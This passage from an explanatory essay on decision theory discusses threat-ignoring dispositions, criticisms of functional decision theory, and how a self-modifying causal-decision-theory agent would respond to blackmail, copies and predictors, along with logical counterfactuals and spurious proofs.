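The ignorer's disposition works even though the fulfiller changed first, because the fulfiller is bound to carry out threats but not to make them. Each new threat is a separate decision, which the fulfiller makes after seeing the ignorer's disposition. An earlier threat to set off the bomb if the other ever became an ignorer would have removed this option. Like the commitments of the Baron and the Countess, each disposition helps its holder only if the other side sees it in time. The victim must see the fulfiller's disposition while still able to yield, and the fulfiller must see the ignorer's before making the threat. The lapse is fatal because the ignorer's disposition is in place but the fulfiller is no longer aware of it.

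Parfit examined three versions of the principle that it is rational to act on a rational disposition. The first version requires only that one had good reason to acquire the disposition. On this version, the ignorer should keep the coconut and die, a conclusion that Gauthier once accepted. The second version requires that one still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made one's life go better. Parfit answered with a case in which being a threat-ignorer had once saved the ignorer's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has done more good than harm overall, yet it would be absurd to die for a coconut with rescue so near.

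Gauthier's test for policies has the same weakness. If the Baron has already collected a hundred payments, the test permits him to lose 100 by carrying out a failed threat, even though he will keep those payments whatever he does now. His past gains explain why he adopted the policy, but he gains nothing by revealing now.

The third version requires that the disposition benefit the agent at the time of acting. This gives a sensible verdict on the island, but it undermines Gauthier's defense of promises. Being trustworthy is useful while people are making agreements, but someone who could break one quickly and secretly would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to do so.

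In another of Parfit's cases, adapted from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer influence him. The robber sees him take it and gives up. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It was rational for him to take the drug and to be in the state that led him to burn them. Parfit thought burning them was still plainly irrational, particularly since the robber was already convinced and the act did no good.

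Gauthier had also argued that people who accept his view of rationality do better than those who do not. Parfit replied that a belief can be useful without being true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, they would have good reason to acquire that belief, but it would still be false. Gauthier had conceded that a demon could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality.

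In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, David Lewis (1984) criticized Gauthier's step from a rational intention to a rational act. Gauthier thought it inconsistent to accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it required. Lewis disagreed, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different things, and one can approve of the first and condemn the second. On whether to reason from the intention to the act or from the act to the intention, he wrote, "I move neither way". Parfit added that a deterrent policy requires only the intention, and that any retaliation that follows is an unwelcome side effect.

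### Schwarz on giving in

Causal decision theorists can say the same about giving in to a threat. Wolfgang Schwarz did so when he criticized functional decision theory, a rival theory developed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He thought it closely resembled Gauthier's earlier proposals. Followers of functional decision theory use logical counterfactuals, in which a prediction changes along with the choice it predicts. A Countess who reasons this way refuses to pay even after receiving a threat, because if her decision procedure produced a refusal, the Baron would probably have foreseen it and left her alone.

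Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, called this kind of advice insane. He imagined someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well, though not infallibly, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not build a useful reputation. Schwarz thought it obvious that the victim should pay. People known to refuse are less likely to receive such demands, but this victim has already received one, so avoiding blackmail, he argued, is no longer an option.

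A causal decision theorist who has received a threat holds it fixed and compares the consequences of paying and refusing. A functional decision theorist treats the threat as depending on whether they refuse, even though the threat came first. As Schwarz noted, this has the odd result that the case for refusing rests mainly on situations in which nobody makes a threat.

Schwarz also doubted that the required supposition makes sense. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so supposing that it gives a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no full account of how to reason from such suppositions. This is an objection to their theory as it stood, not to refusing to pay. Schwarz admitted that he could not prove from neutral premises that the victim should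 pay.

### Judging a theory by how its followers fare

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for their theory was that its followers do better. Suppose, using the Countess's payoffs, that a blackmailer predicts with 99 per cent accuracy whether a person would pay, threatens only those predicted to pay, and always carries out a threat after a refusal. People who would pay are threatened 99 per cent of the time and lose 10 each time, an average loss of 9.9. People who would refuse are threatened 1 per cent of the time and lose 100 each time, an average loss of 1. Refusers do better on average if the predictions are right more than 10/11 of the time, or about 91 per cent. But among people who have received a threat, refusers do worse, losing 100 instead of 10.

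Schwarz accepted that both comparisons are meaningful. The first is useful to an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. The second compares the acts available to an agent in a given situation. He thought that a theory of rational choice should do well across a wide range of situations, however they came about, but conceded that he could not prove this standard was better.

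One reader of his post replied that if the blackmailer never made mistakes, no refuser would ever receive a threat, so the situation in which refusers do badly could not arise. Schwarz answered that he had deliberately made the blackmailer fallible. Another reader argued on a different forum that the victim might be only a hypothetical person whose reaction determines whether the real victim receives a threat. Schwarz understood the argument, but replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical.

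Average success is also a doubtful standard because someone might reward irrationality. Suppose an eccentric takes 20 from everyone who follows functional decision theory, whatever they do. In the example above, followers of the theory would then lose 21 on average, while people who pay blackmailers would lose 9.9. Nobody would conclude that the eccentric had made it irrational to refuse to pay. Schwarz's critic said that no decision theory could solve such a problem, so it should not count against any of them. Yudkowsky and Soares restricted their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma. This case is not fair because the eccentric responds to which theory people follow.

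The toxin puzzle is harder to exclude as unfair. If the donor judges people's intentions by predicting whether they will drink, he is responding to what they would do, so the case seems fair. People who would drink become millionaires. On Kavka's view the donor pays them to be irrational, while on Gauthier's he pays them to be sensible. The fact that they get rich doesn't settle which view is right, because Kavka already agrees that it would be good to be able to form the intention. He denies only that there is a reason to drink once the money has or has not arrived. Schwarz pointed out that causal decision theorists can similarly call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. He saw no neutral definition of fairness on which functional decision theory always does best.

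He also constructed a case in which he thought followers of functional decision theory do worse even though nobody punishes them. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he values existing even if he is miserable. A functional decision theorist therefore has children and is miserable, while a causal decision theorist avoids the misery by remaining childless. The man's disposition had no influence on his father, so the usual argument that a useful disposition brings better opportunities gives him no reason to have children.

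Schwarz proposed making an agent resist blackmail by changing what it cares about and leaving causal decision theory alone. If the victim is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, refusing is the best act by the victim's own values. Lewis had considered a similar point about retaliation. Implanting an intention to retaliate in oneself seems to require implanting a desire to do so, and retaliating would then satisfy that desire. He thought retaliating would be rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire clashed with all of one's others.

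Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, described how a causal agent could use penalties to bind itself to refusing threats. An agent that merely adopts a policy of refusing will want to drop it as soon as a threat arrives. Pruss imagined an agent that can lower the utility it assigns to an outcome but can never raise it again. If the Countess attaches a penalty of 91 to paying a blackmailer, paying gives her −101 and refusing gives her −100, so she refuses. She could make herself pay by attaching a new penalty to refusing, but she has no reason to, because she would then end up with −101 instead of −100. A Baron who knows about the first penalty before he commits himself will make no threat.

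## What a causal decision theorist would change about itself

The Countess's penalty on paying blackmailers protects her against one kind of threat. An agent that could rewrite its whole decision procedure would not need a separate penalty for every threat it might meet, and a CDT agent would often have good reason to make some changes. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how a CDT agent with this ability would change itself, because they wanted to know whether designers of AI systems could leave the choice of a decision theory to the system. They concluded that the agent would fix some of its weaknesses but resist fixing others.

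### Before and after the copying

One of their cases is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The agent's payoff is listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The other player is an exact copy of the agent and runs the same deterministic program, so both must make the same choice. A CDT agent still holds the copy's choice fixed when it evaluates its own, because neither choice causes the other. If *p* is the probability that the copy cooperates, the expected payoff is 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

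Now suppose the agent can modify itself, and events happen in this order:

1. The agent has a chance to modify itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. The agent and its copy each have a chance to modify themselves.
4. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The copy will inherit any change the agent makes at step 1, so the change affects how both play. If the agent changes nothing, both will defect and it will get 1. If it installs a rule to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2. A CDT agent therefore installs the rule, and would give up almost 1 unit of payoff to do so.

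If the agent misses this chance, under CDT it should not install the rule at step 3. The copy now exists separately, so nothing the agent does to itself can change how the copy plays. Installing the rule would lower the agent's payoff by 1 whatever the copy did, so the agent would give up almost 1 unit to stop anyone from installing it. The copy reasons in the same way, and both defect.

A CDT agent wants the same things at steps 1 and 3, but it holds different things fixed. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences combined with its method of working out what would happen under each option. At step 1, the agent's target allows the copy's behavior to vary with the agent's choice. By step 3, the agent can no longer causally influence the copy's behavior, and its target has changed. At step 1 the agent can foresee this change and see that its later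 self will choose badly by the standard of its current target, so it is willing to pay to bind itself.

Soares and Fallenstein think it would also be sensible to cooperate with an inexact copy that makes the same choice as the agent 90 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperators would average 1.8 and defectors 1.2.

### Son-of-CDT

Decision theorists on Less Wrong call the procedure that a CDT agent would choose to turn itself into "son-of-CDT". On Soares and Fallenstein's account, an agent that modifies itself adopts the rule of always doing what would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals at the time of the modification. The agent considers how its new procedure will affect anyone who later copies or examines it, but it treats copies that already exist, and predictions based on its old procedure, as fixed.

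Suppose an agent makes this change on Monday and then faces Newcomb's problem. If the predictor scanned it on Tuesday, the new procedure influenced the prediction, so the agent takes only the opaque box. If the predictor scanned it on Sunday, the agent treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes, even if the Sunday scan was just as accurate. If the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends taking both boxes from the perspective of any time after the birth, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024).

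Whether the modified agent treats a prediction as fixed depends on which version of the agent the predictor examines. If the agent's code is saved on Sunday, the agent modifies itself on Monday, and a predictor reads the saved code on Friday, the agent still treats the prediction as fixed, because the modification did not affect the saved file.

This description assumes that predictors will keep using old information. If every predictor examined the agent again after any change, a CDT agent would have reason to adopt a procedure that always took one box. So what son-of-CDT does depends on what the agent expects others to do after it changes.

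### Blackmail by someone who has the code

A blackmailer can exploit this cutoff. Soares and Fallenstein begin with a simpler case called counterfactual blackmail. An AI system has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of its code and can use it to predict the system's behavior perfectly. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost the system and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the system can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only when quite sure that the system will pay.

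Unlike the Baron, the researcher does not have to decide whether to carry out the threat after a refusal, because the virus will activate by itself. A CDT agent that finds the virus already released will pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher can see this in the agent's code and so releases the virus. An agent that would refuse to pay would lose nothing, because the researcher would never release the virus.

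If the agent could modify itself before the researcher obtained its code, then under CDT it should install a rule to refuse. The researcher would find the rule in the code and leave the agent alone, saving it $100 million. The agent made the same kind of early commitment before the copying.

In "retro blackmail", the researcher has the agent's original code. The agent can modify itself after the researcher obtains this code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher takes this opportunity into account, so the question is whether the agent, still running its original code, would use it to install a rule to refuse.

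Let *q* be the agent's probability that the researcher will release the virus. The researcher's decision depends on the agent's original code, which the agent can no longer change, so a CDT agent uses the same *q* whether or not it installs the rule. It expects to lose 150*q* million dollars with the rule and 100*q* million without it, so it doesn't install it. The researcher can work this out from the code, so he releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the code had shown that the agent would install the rule, the researcher would have done nothing.

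Soares and Fallenstein state the two ways of reasoning in the first person. An agent that started out with CDT reasons, in effect, "My choice doesn't control what the instance of me that a blackmailer would study chooses. If that instance would install the rule, nobody will threaten me and it makes no difference what I do. If it wouldn't, I will face a threat, and the rule will only stop me from paying." By this reasoning, the rule can't help the agent and may hurt it. The same argument counted against the Countess's policy of refusal when the Baron could not see the policy.

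The other agent notes that the instance is running the same program and considering the same question, so it will reach the same conclusion. If the agent installs the rule, the instance will too, and blackmailers who examine the original code will leave it alone. Otherwise, neither will install it, and the blackmail will go ahead. The agent installs the rule because of this logical counterfactual.

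The CDT agent would turn down the rule even if it could adopt it before the researcher got any code, as long as it expected the researcher to get the original version. It might even pay to avoid the rule. If it is certain that the instance would not install the rule, it is also certain that the virus is coming. The rule would then increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to prevent the change. An agent that did so and then paid the blackmail would lose $149 million in all, whereas an agent whose program accepted the rule for free would lose nothing.

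That figure depends on what the agent believes about the instance. If the agent thought there was only a 50 per cent chance that the instance would turn down the rule, it would pay at most $25 million. If the agent was certain that the instance would accept the rule, it would expect no threat and not care whether it had the rule.

### The $9.99 demand

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2018 that a CDT agent would pass on a similar weakness to any successor it built. Michael Cohen had suggested that a superintelligent AI with good goals would turn out well even if it followed CDT. Yudkowsky's example was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal.

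Suppose a CDT agent proposes how to split $10 with a rival that follows logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes functional decision theory. The rival predictably rejects any offer below $9.99. If the CDT agent knows this, it will offer $9.99, since one cent is better than nothing.

Cohen asked why the CDT agent could not foresee this and replace itself with something less exploitable before any rival existed. Yudkowsky replied that the rival would ignore the attempt. The rival would already have worked out how a CDT agent responds to stubborn rivals, and would reject low offers from whatever successor the agent built. The CDT agent would see no way for its choice of successor to influence this policy, so it would treat the policy as fixed and build a successor that gave in.

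Cohen doubted that the rival could define its target. A CDT agent might build almost anything, depending on which rivals it expected to meet. If the rival would treat any kind of successor fairly, the agent would build that kind. Otherwise, the rival would have to treat every agent created after a CDT agent unfairly. Some human has presumably followed CDT already, so the rival would have to treat every AI built from now on unfairly, even one that followed logical decision theory. Yudkowsky answered that son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build, so the rival could recognize it. Another participant objected that the rival would also need to know where the successor came from, which the successor could try to hide.

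The CDT agent acts first in this exchange, since it can build its successor before the rival exists. But Yudkowsky's argument requires both agents to treat the rival's policy as coming first. The rival chooses its demand by considering how the CDT agent would respond, and the CDT agent takes that demand as fixed when it designs its successor. The result reverses if the CDT agent expects the rival to examine the successor before deciding what to accept. The CDT agent would then build a successor that never offered more than one cent, and a rival that took this as given would accept the cent.

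If the rival insists on $9.99 and the successor cannot offer more than one cent, both get nothing. The rival is therefore betting that the CDT agent will foresee its policy. Suppose the rival could get $5 for certain by demanding an equal split. Insisting on $9.99 would be better only if the CDT agent had more than about a 50 per cent chance of foreseeing the demand and giving in. Yudkowsky assumes that this is close to certain, which may be reasonable if each agent can model the other well.

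Unlike Yudkowsky's stubborn rival, the researcher in retro blackmail responds to what the agent's program would do, and leaves the agent alone if it would refuse. A researcher as stubborn as the rival might release the virus anyway, and refusing would then cost the agent $150 million instead of $100 million. The rule recommended in the second monologue is right only because the researcher's decision depends on the agent's.

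### Whether early commitment is enough

Someone who accepts CDT might conclude that an agent should modify itself as early as it can. The agent would not have to foresee each threat, since son-of-CDT is a general rule for everything that later depends on the new procedure. The only remaining losses would come from people using information from before the modification, and these might be rare.

Soares and Fallenstein reply that anyone who has the original code can deliberately create such cases, and will have good reason to if it is profitable. Changing the procedure early also does not remove old copies of the code. Even a version of CDT that chose whole policies instead of single acts would pay in retro blackmail, because no policy it could choose now would affect the earlier version.

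An agent could move the cutoff further back and act as it would have committed itself to act before it existed, or even before the universe began. This agent would refuse to pay in retro blackmail, since its imagined commitment comes before any version of its code. But a CDT agent has no causal reason to adopt this rule, just as it had none to adopt the rule to refuse.

Dating the commitment earlier also doesn't cover every case. Suppose two civilizations that have never been in contact build AI systems that happen to run the same program, and the systems later meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their choices will match, but neither could have influenced the other by committing itself, however early it did so. An agent that cooperates because the programs match is relying on something other than an imagined causal commitment.

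A philosopher might instead defend CDT as a standard for judging acts, not as a procedure that agents should always follow. Such a standard can recommend adopting a different procedure without contradiction, as Parfit's threat-ignorer illustrates. On this view, the agent in retro blackmail is unlucky, because someone has examined an old version of it and nothing it can do now will cause that person to reach a different conclusion. This defense is consistent, but anyone who adopts it must accept that a CDT agent cannot always protect itself by making commitments.

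*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proves that agents who follow CDT get higher expected utility than agents who follow evidential decision theory if two conditions hold. The agents must have correct models of their situation, and their decision theory must affect their utility only through the acts it recommends. The theorem does not apply to either kind of blackmail by the researcher, because both violate the second condition. The agent's decision theory affects whether the researcher releases the virus, which happens before the agent pays or refuses.

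### The simulation defense

Another defense keeps CDT but changes what the agent believes about itself. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might simulate the agent. If the simulation is good enough, an agent facing the boxes cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causally affects the contents of the opaque box.

Cooper and colleagues work through the numbers. Suppose the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. If it is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. The expected advantage of taking one box is

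0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT now recommends taking one box, assuming that the simulated agent cares about how much money the real one gets. Unlike an agent that uses logical counterfactuals, the CDT agent influences only one of the prediction and the real act, and it does not know which.

The same reasoning applies to retro blackmail. Suppose the researcher runs the original code to see whether the agent would install the rule to refuse, and the agent cannot tell whether it is in that run. If it is, installing the rule prevents the blackmail and saves the real agent $100 million. If it is the real agent and the simulated one did not install the rule, installing it costs $50 million. With equal probabilities, installing the rule gains $25 million on average. Installing it is also the best choice if the agent expects the other instance to do so. A CDT agent with these beliefs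 therefore avoids the blackmail, while son-of-CDT does not.

The agent must take seriously the possibility that it is a simulation. Schwarz would not, because he was sure he was real. A researcher might also predict what the agent will do by analyzing its code without running it, in which case there is no simulation that the agent could be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent could identify with the prediction anyway. If a prediction always matches what the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it like an exact copy of itself.

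Suppose an imperfect predictor flips a coin, simulates the agent if it lands tails, and otherwise guesses at random, so that it is right 75 per cent of the time. An agent who decided in advance would choose one box, which has an expected value of $750,000, compared with $251,000 for both. Once the agent faces the boxes, it must decide how likely it is to be in a simulation. One approach keeps the probability of tails at one half and divides it equally between the simulation and the real choice, which gives one quarter. Another, called thirding, raises the probability of tails to two thirds because the agent then faces the choice twice, and the same division gives one third. Either probability is high enough for CDT to recommend one box.

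Cooper and colleagues asked how far this approach can go. If other people's behavior depends on the agent only through exact copies of it, a result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein implies that the policy that looks best in advance is compatible with CDT and a general form of thirding, meaning that a CDT agent who expects to follow the policy has no reason to depart from it. Other policies, including very bad ones, may also be compatible in this sense.

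In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora wakes twice, the second time with no memory of the first, and her silence helps Dorothea only if she stays silent both times. Theodora thinks much as Dorothea does, so Dorothea can model her as running three simulations of Dorothea each time she wakes and usually copying the majority. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's probability of being a simulation is 6/7.

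Three policies are compatible with CDT. Dorothea can stay silent with probability of about 0.88, which gives her an expected payoff of about 2.19 and is the best policy available. She can always testify, for about 2.08. Or she can stay silent with probability of about 0.36, for about 1.68, which is the worst policy available. The simulation argument makes the best policy defensible for a CDT agent, but something else has to make the agent choose it.

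The approach also works only for some of the ways others might respond to the agent. Cooper and colleagues can represent some responses exactly as the result of a number of simulations. They can approximate any continuous response, meaning one in which small changes in the agent's policy lead to small changes in what others do. But they found discontinuous cases in which no reasonable theory about where one might be makes CDT always compatible with the best policy. A cautious blackmailer may respond discontinuously. Suppose the researcher can calculate the exact probability that the agent will pay, and releases the virus only if that probability is at least 99 per cent. A tiny change in the agent's policy could then decide whether there is a threat, so the positive results do not cover this case.

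Cooper and colleagues also measure success by an evidential standard. For them, the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility given that the agent follows it, including what following it indicates about predictions based on the agent's DNA or old code. A CDT agent planning ahead would often choose a different policy, because it treats those predictions as fixed. Someone who thinks CDT is the right way to judge plans as well as acts may see no reason to adjust beliefs about simulations to reach the evidential answer.

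### Whether agents correct their decision theories

Soares and Fallenstein's argument makes a decision theory look more like a goal than a factual belief that further evidence can correct. This weakens the hope that a CDT agent would discover its mistake and fix it. An agent has reason to get better at hitting its present optimization target, but no general reason to replace that target. A CDT agent that turns down the rule in retro blackmail has not overlooked anything that a better calculation would reveal. It can predict that the researcher will release the virus and still conclude that the rule would not help.

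Evidential decision theorists would also modify themselves, but for different reasons. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the $100 million.

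An evidential agent that receives the message pays because paying is a sign that there is no scandal, even though paying cannot prevent one. Agents who would pay lose about $100.2 million on average, while agents who would refuse lose $0.6 million. A CDT agent refuses without needing a commitment. Before any message arrived, an evidential agent would want to bind itself to refuse.

An evidential agent and a CDT agent would not necessarily end up with the same procedure. An evidential agent would accept the rule to refuse in retro blackmail, because accepting it would be strong evidence that the researcher's instance would accept it too. A CDT agent would pay to avoid the rule. They would still disagree if both had unlimited power to rewrite themselves, because each would judge the proposed change by its own theory.

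The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, likewise assumes in its research agenda that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. It therefore asks how the attitudes of early AI systems and their builders might shape the way later systems bargain. It suggests that this influence could last even if nobody deliberately made the attitudes permanent, but leaves open how strong the influence would be.

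Soares and Fallenstein's argument applies to changes that an agent makes because its current theory recommends them. People sometimes change their minds about decision theory because they think about cases like these and find one line of reasoning more convincing. An AI system that could do philosophy and was willing to act on its conclusions might likewise abandon CDT without first calculating that the change would have good causal effects. Whether it reached a better theory would depend on how well it reasoned, and philosophers have not yet agreed on which theory is correct.

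## What it means to decide first without acting first

An agent that refuses to pay in retro blackmail treats its decision as prior to the researcher's prediction. But the researcher made that prediction earlier, from the agent's old code, and the decision did not cause it. Theorists who think the agent is right have therefore looked for a form of logical dependence under which a decision could come first even if it happens later. This logical order might also settle whether the Baron's threat comes before the Countess's refusal.

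### Supposing a different output

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate this kind of dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both compute 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too, because both displays depend on the same sum, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. The calculators may also both be pink, but that is mere correlation, because if the owner of one had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink.

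A logical counterfactual changes whatever depends logically on the output of the agent's decision procedure and holds everything else fixed. A competent prediction of the agent's act changes too, because the predictor and the agent are in effect doing the same calculation.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes the idea in terms of programs. The agent is a program S that receives an input and must return an output. If another program calls S as a subroutine, one can trace the effects of S's output through the rest of that program. A third program might instead call S′, which is written differently from S but always returns the same output. The choice of output for S then has consequences for this program too, although it never calls S. To estimate such consequences, Dai's agent uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims.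 Dai left the design of this subroutine as an open problem.

As Schwarz objected, all but one of these suppositions are mathematically false, and anything follows from a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false without knowing whether it is. This comparison is more helpful for an agent that does not yet know its output than for one that has already worked it out.

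Logicians still disagree about conditionals with impossible antecedents. On the standard account they are all true, including "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have recovered." In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, Huang and Wen (2026) constructed a system in which some of these conditionals are false. It includes worlds that break the laws of logic, and a selection function picks out the worlds that matter for each supposition. Their rules restrict the selection tightly when the antecedent is possible but barely restrict it when the antecedent is a contradiction. So anyone asking what a predictor would have done if a program had returned a different output would have to build the answer into the selection function.

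### Drawing the dependence as a graph

Soares and Fallenstein examined two attempts to turn logical counterfactuals into a procedure. The first adapts the graphs that causal decision theorists use, in which arrows show what depends on what. In a causal graph of the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, no arrow connects the two acts, so changing one doesn't change the other. A logical graph adds a node for the algorithm that both copies run, with an arrow to each act. The agent sets this node to each policy in turn, follows the arrows to the results, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 1, so the agent cooperates.

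This works once someone has drawn the graph, but nobody has a general method for drawing it. An accurate description of the world might list molecules or transistors, and the agent would have to recognize its own algorithm in that list, perhaps written in another programming language or deliberately disguised.

Partial copies are harder still to model. If an opponent does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise, the opponent's act needs one arrow from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness. With both arrows, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. Without the arrow from the algorithm, defecting is better by 1, so the recommendation depends on whether the modeler includes an arrow that nobody can observe.

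That opponent refers directly to the agent. The Baron may instead have a rough mental model of the Countess, built from years of acquaintance, and it is unclear how much his model would change if her procedure returned "refuse" instead of "pay". If she also has a model of him, the arrows form a circle from her policy to his prediction, to his policy, to her prediction, and back to her policy. Two outcomes fit this circle equally well. In one, she refuses and he makes no threat, and in the other, he threatens and she pays. The modeler can get a single answer by removing an arrow, but this amounts to choosing which of them decides first.

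### Searching for proofs

The second attempt drops the graph. The agent describes its whole environment as a program and searches for proofs about what that program will do. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through its policies and looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that adopting the policy leads to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof.

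Suppose the Baron predicts the Countess perfectly and threatens her only if she would pay. Her possible outcomes are 0, −10 and −100, so the search starts with the best, 0. Paying does not lead to 0, because he would foresee it and threaten her. If she would refuse, he would foresee it and leave her alone, so she would get 0. This can be proved by analyzing his program, so the search returns "refuse". Soares and Fallenstein got the same result for the researcher's blackmail. Nobody has to identify the copies of the agent in advance, because the search for a proof will identify any that the proof depends on.

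The search requires determining whether a proof exists, which no computer can always do. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not write a practical program. A more serious limitation is that the search requires certainty. It cannot handle chance, and it may find no useful proof when other agents are searching for proofs about what it will do.

It can also go wrong in very simple cases. Consider a program that always outputs "Low", in an environment that pays 3 for High, 2 for Medium and 1 for Low. The axioms prove that this program never outputs "Medium". They therefore also prove that if the program outputs "Medium", it receives 3, because a false statement implies anything. A search that tries Medium before High may then identify Medium as the program's best policy. This error cannot arise when the search evaluates the procedure running it. If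 the axioms proved that this procedure never adopts a certain policy, the search would eventually use that proof to adopt the policy, and the axioms would be inconsistent.

Agents with a slightly different design can choose the worse option. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though it would get more money by taking the $10.

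Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose the agent's axioms prove P.
2. The agent will eventually find the proof and take the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, since the agent gets $5. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the $10, and logic counts a conditional with a false antecedent as true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
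5. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, any system of this kind that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved a claim that is true only because it rejects the $10.

A Countess with the same design would give in to blackmail. Suppose she refuses unless she can prove that refusing is worse than paying, and let P be "if I pay, I end with −10, and if I refuse, I end with −100". If P is provable, she pays. The Baron foresees this and threatens her, so she ends with −10. The claim about refusing is then true only because she does not refuse. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and she pays, although refusing would have left her with 0.

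One possible repair is for the agent to look for short proofs first, which works in the simplest version of the problem. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer as the environment becomes harder to analyze, whereas genuine proofs do. Alternatively, the agent could reason with probabilities and evaluate each act by conditioning on it. But an act the agent knows it will not take has probability zero, so the conditional probability is 0/0, which is undefined. Adding a little uncertainty makes the conditional probability defined but not sensible. For example, an agent might always turn left at a fork just because it believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.

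Demski and Garrabrant also consider making the agent occasionally try every act at random, so that it learns from experience. This removes many errors, but it teaches the agent what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose the Countess nearly always pays, but refuses at random one time in a hundred. The Baron cannot foresee these refusals, so he has already threatened her when they happen, and she loses 100 each time. She learns that refusing loses her ten times as much as paying. If she always refused, he could foresee it and would not threaten her, so she would lose nothing.

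### Logical time

In 2018 Abram Demski described an informal picture of this kind of dependence, which he and some colleagues called logical time. A computation comes later in logical time than the computations its result depends on, regardless of when each one runs. For example, a chess player might consider moving a bishop, play out the rest of the game mentally, lose, and leave the bishop where it is. Nobody plays the imagined game on the board, but the real game depends on its result and so comes logically later.

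An agent that predicts something is therefore later in logical time than the thing it predicts. Two agents who try to predict each other are competing to be later, and Demski warned that trying to be later is not always wise. In Chicken, a driver who correctly predicts that the other will drive straight has to swerve, and would have done better as the driver whose behavior was predicted. A Nash equilibrium looks like a loop in which each player comes after the other, since each strategy is a best reply to the other. Demski left open whether logical time can contain loops.

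He also suggested that every game is in a sense a repeated one. An agent facing a hard problem can study simpler versions of it, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. It can then reward or punish what its opponent did in those versions, and so might cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma that is played only once. This does not determine who should yield to a threat, because repeated games have a very wide range of equilibria. For example, the Countess could learn to pay if the Baron carried out his threats in all the simpler versions, but he could also learn not to threaten her if she always refused.

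Demski made the picture more exact with a toy model in which a program proves every theorem in order of proof length. The shorter a fact's proof, the earlier the fact comes in logical time. But proof length also depends on the axioms. A stronger logic, with more axioms, may have a short proof of a fact that a weaker logic can prove only at great length, if at all. Logical time in this model therefore has two dimensions, proof length and logical strength.

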